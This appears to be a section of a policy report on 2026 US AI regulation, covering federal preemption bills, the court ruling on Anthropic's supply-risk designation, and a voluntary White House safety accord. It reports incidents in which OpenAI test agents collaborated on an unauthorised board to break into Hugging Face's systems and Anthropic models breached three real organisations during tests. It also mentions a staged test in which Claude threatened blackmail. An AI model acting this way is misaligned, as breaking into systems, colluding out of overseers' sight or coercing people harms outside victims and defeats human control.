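The term "black box" did appear in a ruling against the federal government. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk and argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that Anthropic's technology was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model".

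Lin seems to have been referring to model opacity, and her reasoning was sound. If nobody can fully inspect any company's models, their opacity is no reason to punish only one company. But she did not find that opaque models are safe for military use, and the Action Plan had already expressed doubt that they are.

### Three versions of a federal law

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on 20 March 2026. EPIC called the proposal "light on protection", but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, welcomed it. CCIA's economist had estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate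 depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in 2025, then worked on a bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had signed Matsui's letter. They published a draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal programmes into law.

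The draft was a more serious offer than the moratorium because it would have given states something in return. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a virus might have had to explain that to an auditor within six months. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze.

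Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models above SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, incident reports and outside audits. The first two are the main subjects of SB 53 and of Fiefia's bill. States could still apply general laws and protect children.

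In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed to change this into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. For example, if Congress required developers to report incidents within 10 days but did not require audits, the 10-day limit would replace California's 15-day limit, and states could still require yearly audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wanted more incident reporting, and audits of companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

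A federal floor removes the main objection to preemption, which is that a weak federal law might replace a strong state one. But it gives companies much less of the uniformity they want, and when state and federal laws differ, somebody would have to decide which is more protective.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, while Congress was discussing these bills, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in its August 2026 report, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations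 during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests".

These events gave supporters of regulation an answer to Chamber of Progress's complaint that SB 53 might make companies liable for more than a model had "demonstrably done". After July 2026, supporters could point to harm that models had done to real victims, and no longer had to rely on predictions about the next generation of models or on a staged test such as the one in which Claude threatened blackmail.

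OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and stressed its support for federal regulation. It went further on 9 September 2026 and called for mandatory national rules, which Reuters reported in "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules". OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, which gave it a good reason to want its rivals to take precautions too. National rules might also spare it from stricter state ones, so the call does not show that OpenAI had changed its mind about state regulation.

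People can know that the attacks happened without understanding the models, but they need some understanding to tell which remedy will work. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. If so, better isolation and a different scoring method might prevent many similar attacks. If the agents instead had some more general tendency to break into computers, OpenAI would need to change the models themselves.

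The attacks happened during evaluations, so a law that required more tests without requiring companies to contain the models might have caused more attacks. Regulating how companies run tests is a better response than testing less, because a model that attacks outsiders during a test might also do so when a customer uses it.

The Trump administration had already shown that it would restrict a model it considered dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, it used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing concerns that the models could bypass their security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company. This federal oversight was firmer than anything in SB 53, but export controls do not require a developer to look for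 dangers in its next model.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend, during training and use.
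2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer includes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This describes the July incidents so closely that they probably influenced the wording. No company can be sure of keeping the promise. A developer can isolate, watch and test a model, but it can't yet inspect the model's neural network and establish that the model will never break into a computer.

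The companies promised more outside auditing than California requires, since Wiener had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. But the auditor would only assess whether a company's own controls work as intended, much like the auditors in the July 2025 version of his bill. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method. The four layers do not include publishing the results, so a company that found a serious fault could tell only its board. Basu (2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

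The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six companies had just said that they could do audits, which undercuts the argument that audits are too immature to require.

### Did federal oversight follow?

In July 2025 the White House could reasonably say that frontier models should be a federal responsibility. The federal government pays for much of the country's basic research and has experts on weapons, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. The Action Plan's description of models as opaque does not require 50 states to write their own tests.

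The position became harder to defend. More than 16 months later, CAISI's evaluations still depended on cooperation, the accord was voluntary, and no federal law required developers to test frontier models. The White House had asked Congress for a national standard, so Congress shares the blame. But the White House tried to stop Utah from requiring safety plans and incident reports before that standard existed. Although it accepted that people could not reliably predict what these models would do, it opposed a modest bill that would have let the public see what companies were doing about the problem.

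The gap in oversight was smaller than it might have been, partly because the White House did not get everything it wanted. Neither the order nor the accord repealed SB 53, so the largest developers still had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to California. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, states could not have enforced even those duties when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

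*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion on 1 December 2026 between Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA. Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive federal law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect one either. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also said that legislators need to decide what an audit would measure before they require audits. Fiefia planned to reintroduce his bill in Utah, where legislators were considering compulsory audits.
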